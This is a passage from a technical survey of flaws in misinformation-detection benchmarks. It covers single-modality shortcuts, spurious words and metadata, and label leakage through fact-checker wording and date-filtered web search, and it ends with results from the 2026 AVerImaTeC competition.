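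NewsCLIPpings uses each caption in both classes. VERITE does the same with its true captions and the images they belong to, which its builders call modality balancing. The article about the collapsed railway bridge, for example, supplies three items:

| Photograph | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge in Murmansk | Railway bridge that collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | true |
| Bridge in Murmansk | Railway bridge that collapsed in 2022 during the war in Ukraine | miscaptioned |
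| Similar bridge in Chile | Railway bridge that collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | out of context |

The true pair and the out-of-context pair have the same caption, so a text-only model has to give them the same answer and will get at least one wrong. An image-only model will also get at least one wrong when judging the true pair and the miscaptioned pair, because they have the same image.

VERITE limits one-modality models without reducing them to guessing, because each false caption and each out-of-context image appears in only one pair. The benchmark has 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out-of-context pairs. A text-only model that recognised every false caption and called everything else true would get 676 of the 1,000 pairs right, or 67.6%. An image-only model that recognised every out-of-context image and called everything else true would get 66.2%.

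Actual detectors scored far below these limits. Across eight combinations of training data, the text-only versions scored between 33.1% and 43.7%, the image-only versions between 33.2% and 37.5%, and the main image-text version between 47.7% and 52.1%. Always answering "true" would score 33.8%. VERITE therefore separates detectors that use both inputs from those that don't, although none of these was good at the task. Even the best one recognised only a third of the miscaptioned pairs.

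Papadopoulos and colleagues then removed the balance by splitting VERITE into two tests with two classes each. In the test of true against out-of-context pairs, both classes have the same captions, and the text-only versions scored between 46.5% and 50.6%. In the test of true against miscaptioned pairs, the images are the same but the captions differ. The text-only version did better than the main image-text version with three of the five training sets, with the largest gap at 64.8% to 58.4%.

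So the captions still contained some clue to falsehood, even though the builders had rewritten the true and false ones to match in form. The clue may be in the content, since a false caption has to make a more striking claim to be worth spreading. Recombining the three classes doesn't remove the clue, but it adds 324 items on which the clue is useless. The researchers therefore advise against reporting the two halves as separate benchmarks.

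Balancing only works for falsehoods about the relation between an image and a caption, so VERITE leaves out images forged to deceive and invented claims with decorative pictures, both of which are common in real misinformation.

### Removing one modality at test time

Training a separate detector on each modality shows how well that input alone predicts the label. Withholding one input from a trained image-text detector shows how much that detector depends on it. When Sharma and Patil did this with their 675 trained detectors, withholding the image lowered macro-precision by 13.4 points on average, and withholding the text lowered it by 4.8.

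| Benchmark | Both inputs | Text withheld | Image withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 73.2 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| MiRAGeNews | 88.3 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| VLDBench | 62.8 | 61.5 | 53.9 |

Withholding the image caused the largest loss on MiRAGeNews, at 21.7 points. This fits the dataset's design, in which every fake has a generated image. A second analysis gave similar results using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its input features. It attributed 67.1% of the predictions on MiRAGeNews to the image, 63.8% on VLDBench and 53.8% on MMFakeBench.

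A small loss from removing one input can mean either that the input contains no useful information or that the other input contains the same information. GPT-4 wrote every fake caption in MiRAGeNews, so the text is also a strong clue, but it adds little for a detector that already recognises the fake picture. On VLDBench the detectors read only the opening of each article, so the loss of 1.4 points is weak evidence about the value of the full text.

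A large drop in score when one modality is withheld can also be misleading, because a detector trained on complete pairs has never processed an incomplete one. For one design on MiRAGeNews, withholding the image cut macro-precision from 91.4 to 47.9, but the area under the curve was still 87.3. The detector could still separate the classes well using the text alone, but its decision threshold no longer worked. Anyone running this test should therefore report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and should also train one-modality versions for comparison.

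### Words, sources and styles that predict the label

One-modality tests show that a benchmark contains a shortcut but don't identify it. To find it, researchers use models simple enough to inspect, commonly a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and gives each word a weight for or against the label "fake". The words with the largest weights often reveal the shortcut.

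Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, identified the words most strongly associated with each label in FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles with labels from fact-checking sites. The top five for unreliable news were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer", while those for reliable news included ordinary words such as "season", "awards" and "at". One of the sites, GossipCop, checks celebrity gossip, so famous names are much more common in the unreliable class. A detector that learned this pattern would tend to classify any article about a film star as unreliable. The dataset labels an article about celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York as unreliable, even though it quotes their actual posts.

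The word counter was about 78% accurate from the titles alone. A detector built on BERT, a much larger language model, reached only 81% with the whole article. On the text of Fakeddit, the word counter scored 86.9% and BERT 86.4%. One of the word counter's most heavily weighted words there was "psbattle", a photo-editing contest's tag, which Nakamura and colleagues had meant to strip from the titles. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing a simple model's score with every new dataset. If that score is close to the best system's and the simple model relies on words with no bearing on truth, the dataset is probably biased.

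Models can also use an article's source as a shortcut. On NELA, which labels articles by outlet, the language model RoBERTa was 96.9% accurate with a random split but 80.4% accurate on outlets absent from the training set. Part of what it had learned was therefore to recognise each article's outlet.

The most thorough search of this kind concerns a text-only corpus known as ISOT, on which detectors routinely report 99% accuracy. It pairs 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, reproduced the 99% with a word-based classifier and then looked for its causes:

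- **Metadata.** Each article has a subject field, and the real and fake articles use entirely different subjects. A classifier that saw only this field, and none of the text, got every label right.
- **A source tag.** The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- **Duplicates.** With a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set.

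Removing all three lowered the F1 score only from 99.4 to 98.1, because the writing style still revealed the label. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays marked Reuters copy, while "video" and "getty" marked the flagged websites. Deleting the 1,000 highest-weighted words still left an F1 of 92.6, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 93.3. Removing giveaway words one at a time can't clean such a corpus. The real and fake articles would have to come from the same outlets.

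Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. None of them did as well as always answering "real", which would have been right 56.4% of the time. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415, so the change in length probably explains some of the failure. But a detector that had learned to judge truth should still have done better than always answering "real".

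DistilBERT, a small neural language model, beat the word-based classifier on the ordinary test but lost more than twice as much ranking accuracy when the test articles covered subjects not in its training set. In that setup, its F1 was 99.95 on validation articles, which covered the same subjects as the training set, but 25.9 on the test articles, so a builder who looked only at validation scores would have missed the drop.

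These tools also work on images. A benchmark builder could train a classifier on only their width, height, file format and amount of compression. If it scored well above guessing, the true and false images would differ in ways unrelated to what they show.

### Reversing a shortcut

Finding a clue in the data does not prove that a detector uses it. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether detectors use such clues, on 16 text-only benchmarks. They built training sets in which a feature went with one label and test sets in which it went with the other. For example, most fake posts in the training set might be negative in tone and most real ones positive, with the pattern reversed in the test set. A detector that judges tone would then be wrong most of the time, while one that judges truth would be unaffected.

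The first tests used features that already vary within the benchmarks: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. Reversing sentiment cut the accuracy of the language model DeBERTa from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME and from 85.0% to 35.0% on Twitter15, but left it at 100% on one Kaggle collection. The percentages suggest that some of these test sets had only a few dozen items, so the individual results are rough.

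They then added their own features by having Llama 3 rewrite the items, for example in a formal or informal tone. Human annotators found that the rewriting had seldom changed whether an item was true. The table shows average accuracy over the 16 benchmarks for five of the seven detectors.

| Detector | Original items | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
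| Mistral (zero-shot) | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 (zero-shot) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| BERT (trained) | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| CATCH (trained, designed to resist bias) | 78.2 | 17.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 |

An accuracy of 7% on a two-class task is much worse than guessing, so the trained detectors must have followed the added feature almost every time. After training on the sentiment-altered items, DeBERTa also became better at ordinary sentiment classification. Its confidence rose while its detection accuracy fell.

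Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 imitate writers of different ages and genders, but annotators could hardly tell the versions apart. Reversing these features lowered the trained detectors' scores by only a few points. This control shows that the rewriting alone did not cause the collapse.

The experiment shows how readily detectors learn a shortcut planted in the training data, but not that the released benchmarks contain one as strong. In PHEME, for instance, sentiment, style, topic and predictability are distributed similarly across true and false posts. The bag-of-words list and the metadata test are better for finding the shortcuts a benchmark contains, and the reversal test is better for showing which of them a detector has learned.

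### Judging modality bias item by item

A benchmark can have a moderate average bias because every item is slightly biased or because a quarter of its items can be solved from one modality. Builders who want to remove or label such items need to assess each item separately. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this in *Unveiling Modality Bias* by combining three methods. Each method labels an item as image-biased, text-biased or balanced, and the item gets the majority label.

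The simplest of the three uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the team members are the image and the text. Three fine-tuned detectors judge the item, one from the image, one from the text and one from both. A correct answer earns as many points as there are inputs (one or two), and a wrong answer earns none. The image's share is what it adds, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs could arrive:

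φ(image) = ½ × [V(image) + V(image and text) − V(text)]

Here V is the number of points earned with the inputs in brackets.

Take one of the researchers' own examples, a photograph of an implausibly fat cat with an ordinary caption. Suppose the image-only detector correctly calls it fake, the text-only detector wrongly calls it real, and the detector with both inputs is right. Then V(image) = 1, V(text) = 0 and V(image and text) = 2. The image's share is ½ × (1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5. The text's share, from the same formula with the two inputs swapped, is ½ × (0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5. The image has the larger share, so the item is image-biased. The other possible outcomes when the full detector is right work out as follows:

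| Image-only detector | Text-only detector | Image's share | Text's share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | image-biased |
| wrong | right | 0.5 | 1.5 | text-biased |
| right | right | 1 | 1 | balanced |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 1 | balanced |

In the last two rows, an item that a model can solve from either input alone gets the same verdict as an item that needs both. This is a weakness because the first item doesn't test whether the model compares the two inputs.

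The second method measures how strongly an LVLM's answer depends on the image and text parts of its input. It counts an item as balanced if the image and text shares differ by less than 25 percentage points. The third method splits the image into its main object and the rest, and the text into its key words and the rest. It then estimates which part or combination of parts changes the detectors' output most.

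To check the results, three graduate students rated 300 items from each of Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. They scored how well they could judge each item from the image alone, from the text alone, and only from the two together. By these ratings, about three-quarters of the items from each benchmark were balanced. The vote agreed with the students on 79.3% of the Fakeddit items and 83.3% of those from MMFakeBench.

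These figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "balanced" would have agreed on about 75% and 73.7%. None of the three methods alone beat that baseline on either benchmark. In MMFakeBench, the vote caught about 36 of roughly 40 text-biased items but only about nine of the 39 or so image-biased ones. Most of the image-biased items it missed were skilful edits or images from recent generators. Replacing one of the underlying detectors lowered agreement on MMFakeBench to as little as 60%. For now, the method can suggest items for a person to review, but it is not reliable enough to clean a benchmark unsupervised.

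Another result from Lin and colleagues shows that human ratings have limits too. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on only the text of 3,600 MMFakeBench items, and it got all 400 validation items right. The LVLM MiniCPM-V 2.6 also got all 400 right from the images alone. Always answering "fake" would have scored 69%.

Models can't get a perfect score from text alone by judging whether each item is true, because many of MMFakeBench's mismatched items have genuine newspaper captions that don't show whether the photograph is the right one. The models may have recognised differences between the sources from which Liu and colleagues assembled the benchmark, or near-copies in the training items, or the test may have been faulty. The researchers treated the result mainly as a problem for their Shapley method, which then labelled every item balanced. It also gives anyone who wants to fine-tune on MMFakeBench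 a reason to run a text-only version first. The students had called three-quarters of the sample balanced because they were looking for evidence a person would use, but a trained model can also use patterns that a person wouldn't.

### When one modality is legitimately enough

A test item can still be valid if one modality is enough to solve it. Lin and colleagues also give the example of a post announcing that Adolf Hitler has come back to life. A detector can correctly reject this post from the text alone, because the claim is impossible wherever it appears. The celebrity names in FakeNewsNet are different, since a title with "Brad Pitt" in it could easily be true. To tell evidence from a shortcut, a benchmark builder can ask whether the clue would still point to "fake" if the items came from another source.

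Whether recognising a generated image counts as a shortcut can depend on the labels. Some benchmarks, such as MMFakeBench, have a class for altered or generated pictures, and recognising one from the image alone is the skill that class tests. If the label is about whether the story is true, a generated picture is only weak evidence, because accurate reports can also have generated illustrations, as some in Weibo26 do.

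Benchmark builders disagree about whether to keep items that can be solved from the image or text alone. VERITE excludes them because it aims to test whether a model relates an image to its caption. A benchmark meant to estimate performance on a social network should include them, because people often post invented claims with decorative pictures. Leaving them out would make the test harder in some respects but less representative.

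A reasonable compromise is to keep both kinds and score them separately. This requires a label for each item, and the labels depend on what annotators are asked. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for where the falsehood lay, and estimated from 300 Fakeddit items that one modality carried it in about 45%, mostly edited pictures. The students rated what a reader needed to judge each item, and their ratings imply a figure of about 25% for their sample.

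### Zero-shot models

A zero-shot LVLM has never seen a benchmark's labels, so it can't have learned that celebrity names mean "unreliable" in FakeNewsNet or that one subject field means "real" in ISOT. The two zero-shot models that Wan and colleagues tested lost at most about six points when the features were reversed. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the reversal was a mismatch between training and test sets and these models had no training set. They also started only a few points above guessing. The result shows that zero-shot testing avoids one source of error, but it doesn't show that the models were judging truth.

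Zero-shot models can still use shortcuts. They may have learned from other text that agency photographs are trustworthy or that sensational wording is suspect, and these shortcuts would raise their scores on a benchmark whose real items all come from large news organisations. Researchers have no training set to inspect for shortcuts, so they have to look for them by changing the test items. For example, they could rewrite a false post in the style of a news agency and see whether the verdict changes.

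Fine-tuning removes the protection that zero-shot testing gives against dataset shortcuts. The perfect one-modality scores on MMFakeBench came from fine-tuned general models, and DistilBERT's collapse on ISOT suggests that a stronger model may learn a shortcut more thoroughly than a weaker one. A results table that mixes fine-tuned and zero-shot LVLMs should mark which models were fine-tuned.

Modality bias is a property of the benchmark items, so it affects every kind of model, whether or not it was trained on the benchmark. If the text alone is enough to reject a claim, a correct answer is no evidence that an LVLM used the image. Testers can measure this by running the same model on the same items with both inputs, with only the text, and with only the image, then comparing the answers with a paired test. The text-only prompt should include a note that the image is missing. Otherwise, the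 model may refuse to answer or describe an image that isn't there, and the drop in its score would partly reflect confusion about the task.

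## Label leakage in claims and in retrieved evidence

Label leakage occurs when an item, or the evidence a model is allowed to read, reveals the verdict. A claim taken from a fact-checker's record may begin "A fake video shows…", and a model can then call it false without knowing anything about the event. Evidence usually leaks the label when a model searches the web and finds the fact-check from which the benchmark took its label, or a later article that repeats it. In both cases, the score overstates how well the model would do on new posts, which come without a verdict.

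### Verdicts in claims and pictures

To avoid misleading readers, fact-checkers tend to include the verdict when they describe a claim. They also stamp words such as "false" across pictures. A benchmark that copies these descriptions or pictures therefore includes the label in its inputs.

The most careful way to remove label leakage from claims is to edit them by hand. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues did this in *DEFAME* (2024) for ClaimReview2024+, a set of 300 claims, 140 of them with images. For example, they changed "Fact Check: Image from Pakistan falsely claims…" to "Image from Pakistan shows…". A second annotator compared every claim with the original article. Editing 25,000 claims this way would not be practical.

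He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, used GPT-4o mini to filter claims for ClaimReview2025Q4, a set of English-language claims from the last quarter of 2025. The filter removed claims that contained giveaway phrases such as "a manipulated image", were incomplete sentences, or opened with "A viral social media post claims", which left 901 claims.

Filtering leaves the remaining claims unaltered but probably changes the mix of claims. Fact-checkers are most likely to write "fake" or "manipulated" about edited and generated pictures, so a filter for these words will remove more claims about such pictures than about others. It may also remove posts that themselves call something fake, such as one that wrongly dismisses a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

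The VeriTaS pipeline rewrites such claims, so it can keep them. The rewriting model's input includes the fact-check and its verdict, which could leak into the new wording. The pipeline's later checks should catch a verdict stated outright, and Rothermel and colleagues also told their human evaluators to reject claims whose text hinted at the verdict and pictures with labels from the fact-check. The evaluators flagged few claims for any reason, so obvious giveaways are probably rare. A rewritten claim might still contain a subtler one that is harder to notice, such as a detail that people mention only when they explain the hoax.

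In *RW-Post*, the main example for pictures, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 1,500 social-media posts from 13,000 articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. They used a GPT model and manual inspection to remove pictures with watermarks such as "fake" or "misleading". A filter that looks for words could miss other marks, such as a red circle around a spliced object or a side-by-side comparison with the original photograph.

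VeriTaS avoids most of these marks by preferring pictures from the original post. Its corrected true claims also reuse the pictures from the false ones, which makes any remaining marks a weaker clue to the label. A remaining stamp reading "false" could appear beside a true claim and mislead the model.

### Verdicts in search results

If a model runs a reverse image search on the photograph of the two Vietnamese siblings, it will probably find several articles explaining that the picture does not come from Nepal. This is useful in a product, because old hoaxes keep coming back and finding an earlier fact-check is the quickest way to deal with them. But if a benchmark took its label from one of those articles, the model has only shown that it can find and copy the answer.

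Later evidence can distort a test even if it includes no fact-check. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts that made this claim, but it allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the claim with articles from 2021 has information that nobody had when people first shared the claim.

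Benchmark builders have three main defences against label leakage. They block fact-checkers' websites, limit searches to pages from before a certain date, or supply a fixed collection of evidence, and they often combine these methods.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports that the organisers of the 2026 competition excluded fact-checkers' pages from the evidence they supplied. Xu and colleagues blocked the major fact-checking sites, and Xiao and colleagues excluded the domains they had used to build XFACTA.

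A blocklist of fact-checking sites still lets through newspapers and blogs that repeat a verdict. A complete list is also hard to compile, because the VeriTaS records alone come from hundreds of publishers, and a list of well-known names would miss most of them. Blocking can also remove useful evidence. If someone reuses a photograph that fact-checkers exposed years ago, a professional would want to see the old article, but the blocklist hides it.

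A date limit on retrieved pages keeps older articles and removes newer ones, but benchmark builders disagree about which date to use. Rothermel and colleagues and the AVerImaTeC organisers allow only pages from before the claim. Xu and colleagues allow pages from before the fact-check, as does *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), which tests models on 621 text-only claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The later limit lets in pages published between the claim and the fact-check, which may include other people's debunking. The earlier limit is stricter but sometimes leaves almost no evidence.

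Both limits depend on knowing when a page's current content was added. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' own date filters on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They checked whether the results contained information from after the cutoff date.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 393 | 389 |
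| At least one page had major later information | 71% | 81% |
| At least one page directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

They traced the leaks to four causes: publishers update old pages, old pages show links to newer stories, search engines get some dates wrong, and what a page leaves out is sometimes a clue to what happened.

El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. A model forecasting from Google results scored 0.24 with leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and 0.10 with pages that leaked strongly.

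These were forecasting questions, so the percentages may not apply to fact-checking, but the causes would, since they are properties of web pages and search engines. For cut-offs in 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of the pages contained information from after the cut-off date, and the share fell for more recent cut-offs. A date filter should therefore work better on the newest quarter of VeriTaS than on a benchmark of claims from 2020.

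Search engines can also leak later information through their ranking, even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became associated with the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" gave mostly ordinary results about the date. The original page of a misused photograph might likewise rank higher once fact-checkers have linked to it.

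Rothermel and colleagues' search tool for VeriTaS relies on such dates. A model can make up to five searches per claim. For each search, the tool takes Google's top ten results, keeps only those dated before the claim, and gives the model the full text of up to three of them where it can download it. Some leakage is likely, but the results suggest that the pages seldom state the verdict outright. On claims from early 2026, search raised GPT-4o's three-category accuracy only from 45.3% to 59.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 44.2% to 50.2%. Both should have gained more if the pages had usually given the answer, unless the models were very poor at searching.

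### How much late evidence raises a score

Lu and Setiawan measured the effect on fact-checking directly, though only for text claims. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims for which annotators had gathered web evidence, and first removed any evidence from fact-checkers' sites. The dataset records when an archive saved each page but not when the page first appeared, so they looked for a date in the web address, then in the page's metadata, and used the archive date only as a latest possible date. This gave a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence. Of these, 419 (18.8%) were from after the claim.

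They then gave the language model Qwen3-14B each claim with up to five pieces of evidence and asked whether the claim was supported or refuted. In one version, the evidence had to be datable to the day of the claim or earlier. In the other, it could come from anywhere in the dataset. Accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with early evidence only, and 84.4% when any evidence was allowed.

Hindsight accounts for only part of the difference of about six points. For more than half of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence that was certainly early enough, so the model had no evidence to read in the stricter version.

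| Claims | Number | Early evidence only | All evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some early evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| No early evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All claims | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.) In the first row, the model had evidence in both versions, so the 3.1 points are the better estimate of what hindsight adds. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit, because the stricter version also excludes early pages they couldn't date. The date rule removed 68% of the evidence the model would otherwise have read, but only 7.7% had a reliable date after the claim. The rest was undated or had only a late archive date, which doesn't show when the page first appeared. They did not check a sample of the recovered dates by hand.

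On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, late evidence made no measurable difference. Only 4.1% of the evidence was from after the claim, and 70% of claims had the same five pieces of evidence in both versions. The amount of leakage therefore depends on how a builder gathers the evidence, and a figure from one benchmark is a poor guide to another. Lu and Setiawan also tested whether models remember outcomes from training, a separate problem that a date limit on evidence cannot solve.

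Their results make scores under a strict date limit harder to interpret. A system may score poorly because it is bad at fact-checking or because there was nothing useful to find on the day of the claim. Reporting the two groups of claims separately, as Lu and Setiawan did, at least makes the difference visible.

### Supplying fixed evidence

A fixed evidence store makes tests repeatable and saves the cost of web searches. To build one for the AVerImaTeC competition, the organisers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write search queries from each claim and from the annotators' questions and answers. They ran the queries on Google with a date limit and added the pages the annotators had used. To imitate the clutter of the web, they also searched for altered versions of the claims with different names, dates or events. They used reverse image search to find pages about each claim's pictures. For the 352 test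 claims, the store lists about 786,000 web addresses from text searches (about 2,200 per claim) and about 9,700 from image searches.

A store like this can fail in several ways:

- **Leaks become permanent.** The organisers collected the pages with the same kind of date filter that El Lahib and colleagues tested, so any late page that got through is now available to every team.
- **Searching becomes easier.** The store includes the pages the annotators found useful, and the queries drew on their answers. A system on the open web has no such guarantee.
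- **Pages are missing.** Only 64% of the addresses from text searches for the test claims yielded readable text, partly because some sites require a login. The winning team, HUMANE, used better software to download pages and increased the amount of text by 24.4% for evidence about the claims' wording and 15.7% for evidence about their pictures.

Live searches miss pages too. Drchal's team also ran its own reverse image searches and had to discard many results from Facebook and Instagram because the sites block automated downloads. The search engine often found nothing for claims from 2022 or for pictures with graphic content.

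RW-Post provides a much smaller set of fixed evidence for each post, usually three to eight pieces that GPT-4o extracted from Snopes's fact-check of that post. Xu and colleagues tested models with and without this evidence on 1,268 posts labelled true, false or unproven. GPT-4o mini was 30.6% accurate with only the text and 84.5% accurate with the text and the evidence. Adding the picture made no real difference (83.8%).

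That jump does not measure the benefit of search, because a Snopes journalist who had already reached a verdict chose every piece of evidence. The test measures whether a model can draw the right conclusion from well-chosen evidence. When GPT-4o mini had to find evidence itself, as part of Xu and colleagues' AgentFact system, accuracy was 57.8%. Their reported recall figures imply that about 64% of the posts are false, so answering "false" every time would have been more accurate, although macro-F1 would have been far lower (about 26 against 48.7).

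Supplied evidence can also contain the fact-checker's opinion. MOCHEG pairs text claims with evidence that professional fact-checkers curated. For a claim that a university had threatened to withdraw a student's place, one passage contains the comment that the threat element "is tricky to pin down". This reads like part of a ruling, not something a fact-checker would find while investigating.

### What search adds on XFACTA

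Xiao and colleagues tested eight search methods on their 240 development posts. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy for the five that used Google. The last column covers the 48 fake posts with an out-of-context image.

| Evidence | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Out-of-context fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Web pages, searching with the post's text | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
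| Images, searching with the post's text | 81.7% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Web pages, searching with the post's image | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Web pages, searching with questions GPT-4o wrote | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Images, searching with questions GPT-4o wrote | 69.2% | 51.7% | 86.7% | 79.2% |

Searching with the post's own text worked best overall. GPT-4o recognised 117 of the 120 real posts instead of 61, because other outlets had usually reported the same event, but it caught only 92 of the 120 fakes instead of 109.

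Out-of-context images account for much of that loss. One example is the photograph of the siblings, captioned "Two siblings after the earthquake in Nepal". A search for the caption confirms the earthquake but finds nothing about the photograph. Without evidence, GPT-4o tends to label the post fake and happens to be right. With evidence that the earthquake was real, it accepts the picture too. It caught 45 out-of-context fakes without evidence and 37 with it.

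GPT-4o also caught fewer of the other types of fake, falling from 51 to 45 of the 56 posts with misleading text and from 26 to 23 of the 29 deepfakes. Some posts have more than one label, so the groups overlap. The same explanation would fit generated pictures of real events, because a text search confirms those events too. Any evidence that makes GPT-4o less inclined to label posts fake will also make it miss some fakes it had caught only because of that inclination.

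The drop on fakes suggests that leakage was limited for those posts. If the searches had often returned corrections of them, GPT-4o should have caught more. The figure for real posts is less certain, since later news reports may have confirmed posts that a reader could not have confirmed on the day they appeared.

Searching with the image should help most with miscaptioned photographs, because it can find the page where the picture first appeared. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it is better for this purpose than using the text to find similar images. The two methods caught almost the same number of the 48 out-of-context fakes (40 and 41), so the conclusion rests on individual cases and on GPT-4o's stated confidence, which averaged 85.2 out of 100 with the image search and 81 with the other method. Confidence is a poor guide here, because GPT-4o was most confident about out-of-context fakes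 (88.7) when it searched for web pages with its own questions, which was also when it got the most of them wrong.

The two best-suited searches, one for the event and one for the picture, can be combined. With results from both in a single prompt, GPT-4o still missed many fakes, in one case because it overlooked the evidence about the image. Its accuracy on fakes rose with a multi-step prompt that has it assess each type of evidence separately and then combine the assessments.

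Weaker models gained less from the text search. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3%, with all of the gain on real posts, and Qwen-VL-7B stayed at about 60%. The source of the pages mattered a little. GPT-4o scored 84.2% with DuckDuckGo and 87.1% with Google. Removing untrustworthy websites from the Google results raised its accuracy to 88.3%, or about three more posts classified correctly.

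Images were less useful as evidence than text, which matches results on MOCHEG. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* found that adding a retrieved picture to good textual evidence on that dataset lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.2% to 63.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.7% to 59.6%. Many of the pictures repeated the text or only showed a person mentioned in the claim.

Search also raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on XFACTA, compared with about 12 on VERITE, 9 on NewsCLIPpings and 5 on a set of claims from Snopes and Reuters. Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 80% to 92% on the samples from these older datasets, much higher than on XFACTA, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to memory.

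### Scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

When a benchmark scores only the label, a model can get full marks by guessing well or copying a verdict. The AVerImaTeC competition therefore asked systems to submit more than a verdict for each claim. They also had to provide up to ten pieces of evidence with their web addresses, a written justification and the questions they asked along the way.

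Gemma 3 27B, an open model, acts as judge and compares these with what the human annotators wrote:

1. **Evidence.** The judge checks which of the annotators' pieces of evidence the system found. If the text of a piece matches and the annotators' version includes an image, the judge also rates the similarity of the images from 0 to 10, and anything below 8 cancels the match. The evidence score is the share of the annotators' pieces that the system found.
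2. **Verdict.** A correct verdict counts only if the evidence score for that claim is at least 0.3. The share of claims that pass both tests is the AVerImaTeC score, which decides the ranking.
3. **Questions and justification.** The judge scores these against the annotators' versions in a similar way, but they do not affect the ranking.

Suppose the annotators recorded three pieces of evidence for the siblings photograph: where it was taken, who took it, and when the earthquake happened. A system that finds only the first has an evidence score of 0.33, which is high enough for its verdict to count. With a fourth recorded piece, the score would be 0.25 and the same correct verdict would not count. The test claims have about three question-and-answer pairs on average, so finding one piece is often enough to meet the threshold.

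The score does not penalise irrelevant evidence, so it favours systems that submit as much as they can. The two leading teams submitted ten or more pieces per claim on average, and the lowest-ranked team submitted three. The score also uses one annotator's route to the verdict as the standard. Annotators who redid some of the claims did not fully reproduce the original questions and answers, so even a careful person would probably score well below 1.

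### Results of the 2026 competition

Fourteen teams took part in the development phase and six in the final test. The baseline is the organisers' own simple system.

| Team | Main model | Questions | Evidence | Justification | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| AIC CTU (Drchal's team) | GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
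| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| fv | not listed | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The top two teams are effectively tied, since 0.5455 and 0.5369 correspond to 192 and 189 of the 352 claims. ADA-AGGR came second with one of the lowest question scores, so good questions were not necessary for a high rank. The four teams below it all had evidence scores of 0.33 or less, so their main difficulty was probably finding evidence that the judge accepted.

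These figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy, because a correct verdict without evidence scores zero. The label imbalance still affects the ranking, since a system that always answered "refuted" would give the right verdict on 78% of the test claims and would only have to find the evidence. Drchal warns that this makes the score a problematic guide to performance in real use. HUMANE passed 57% of the refuted claims and 65% of the supported ones, but none of those labelled "not enough evidence".

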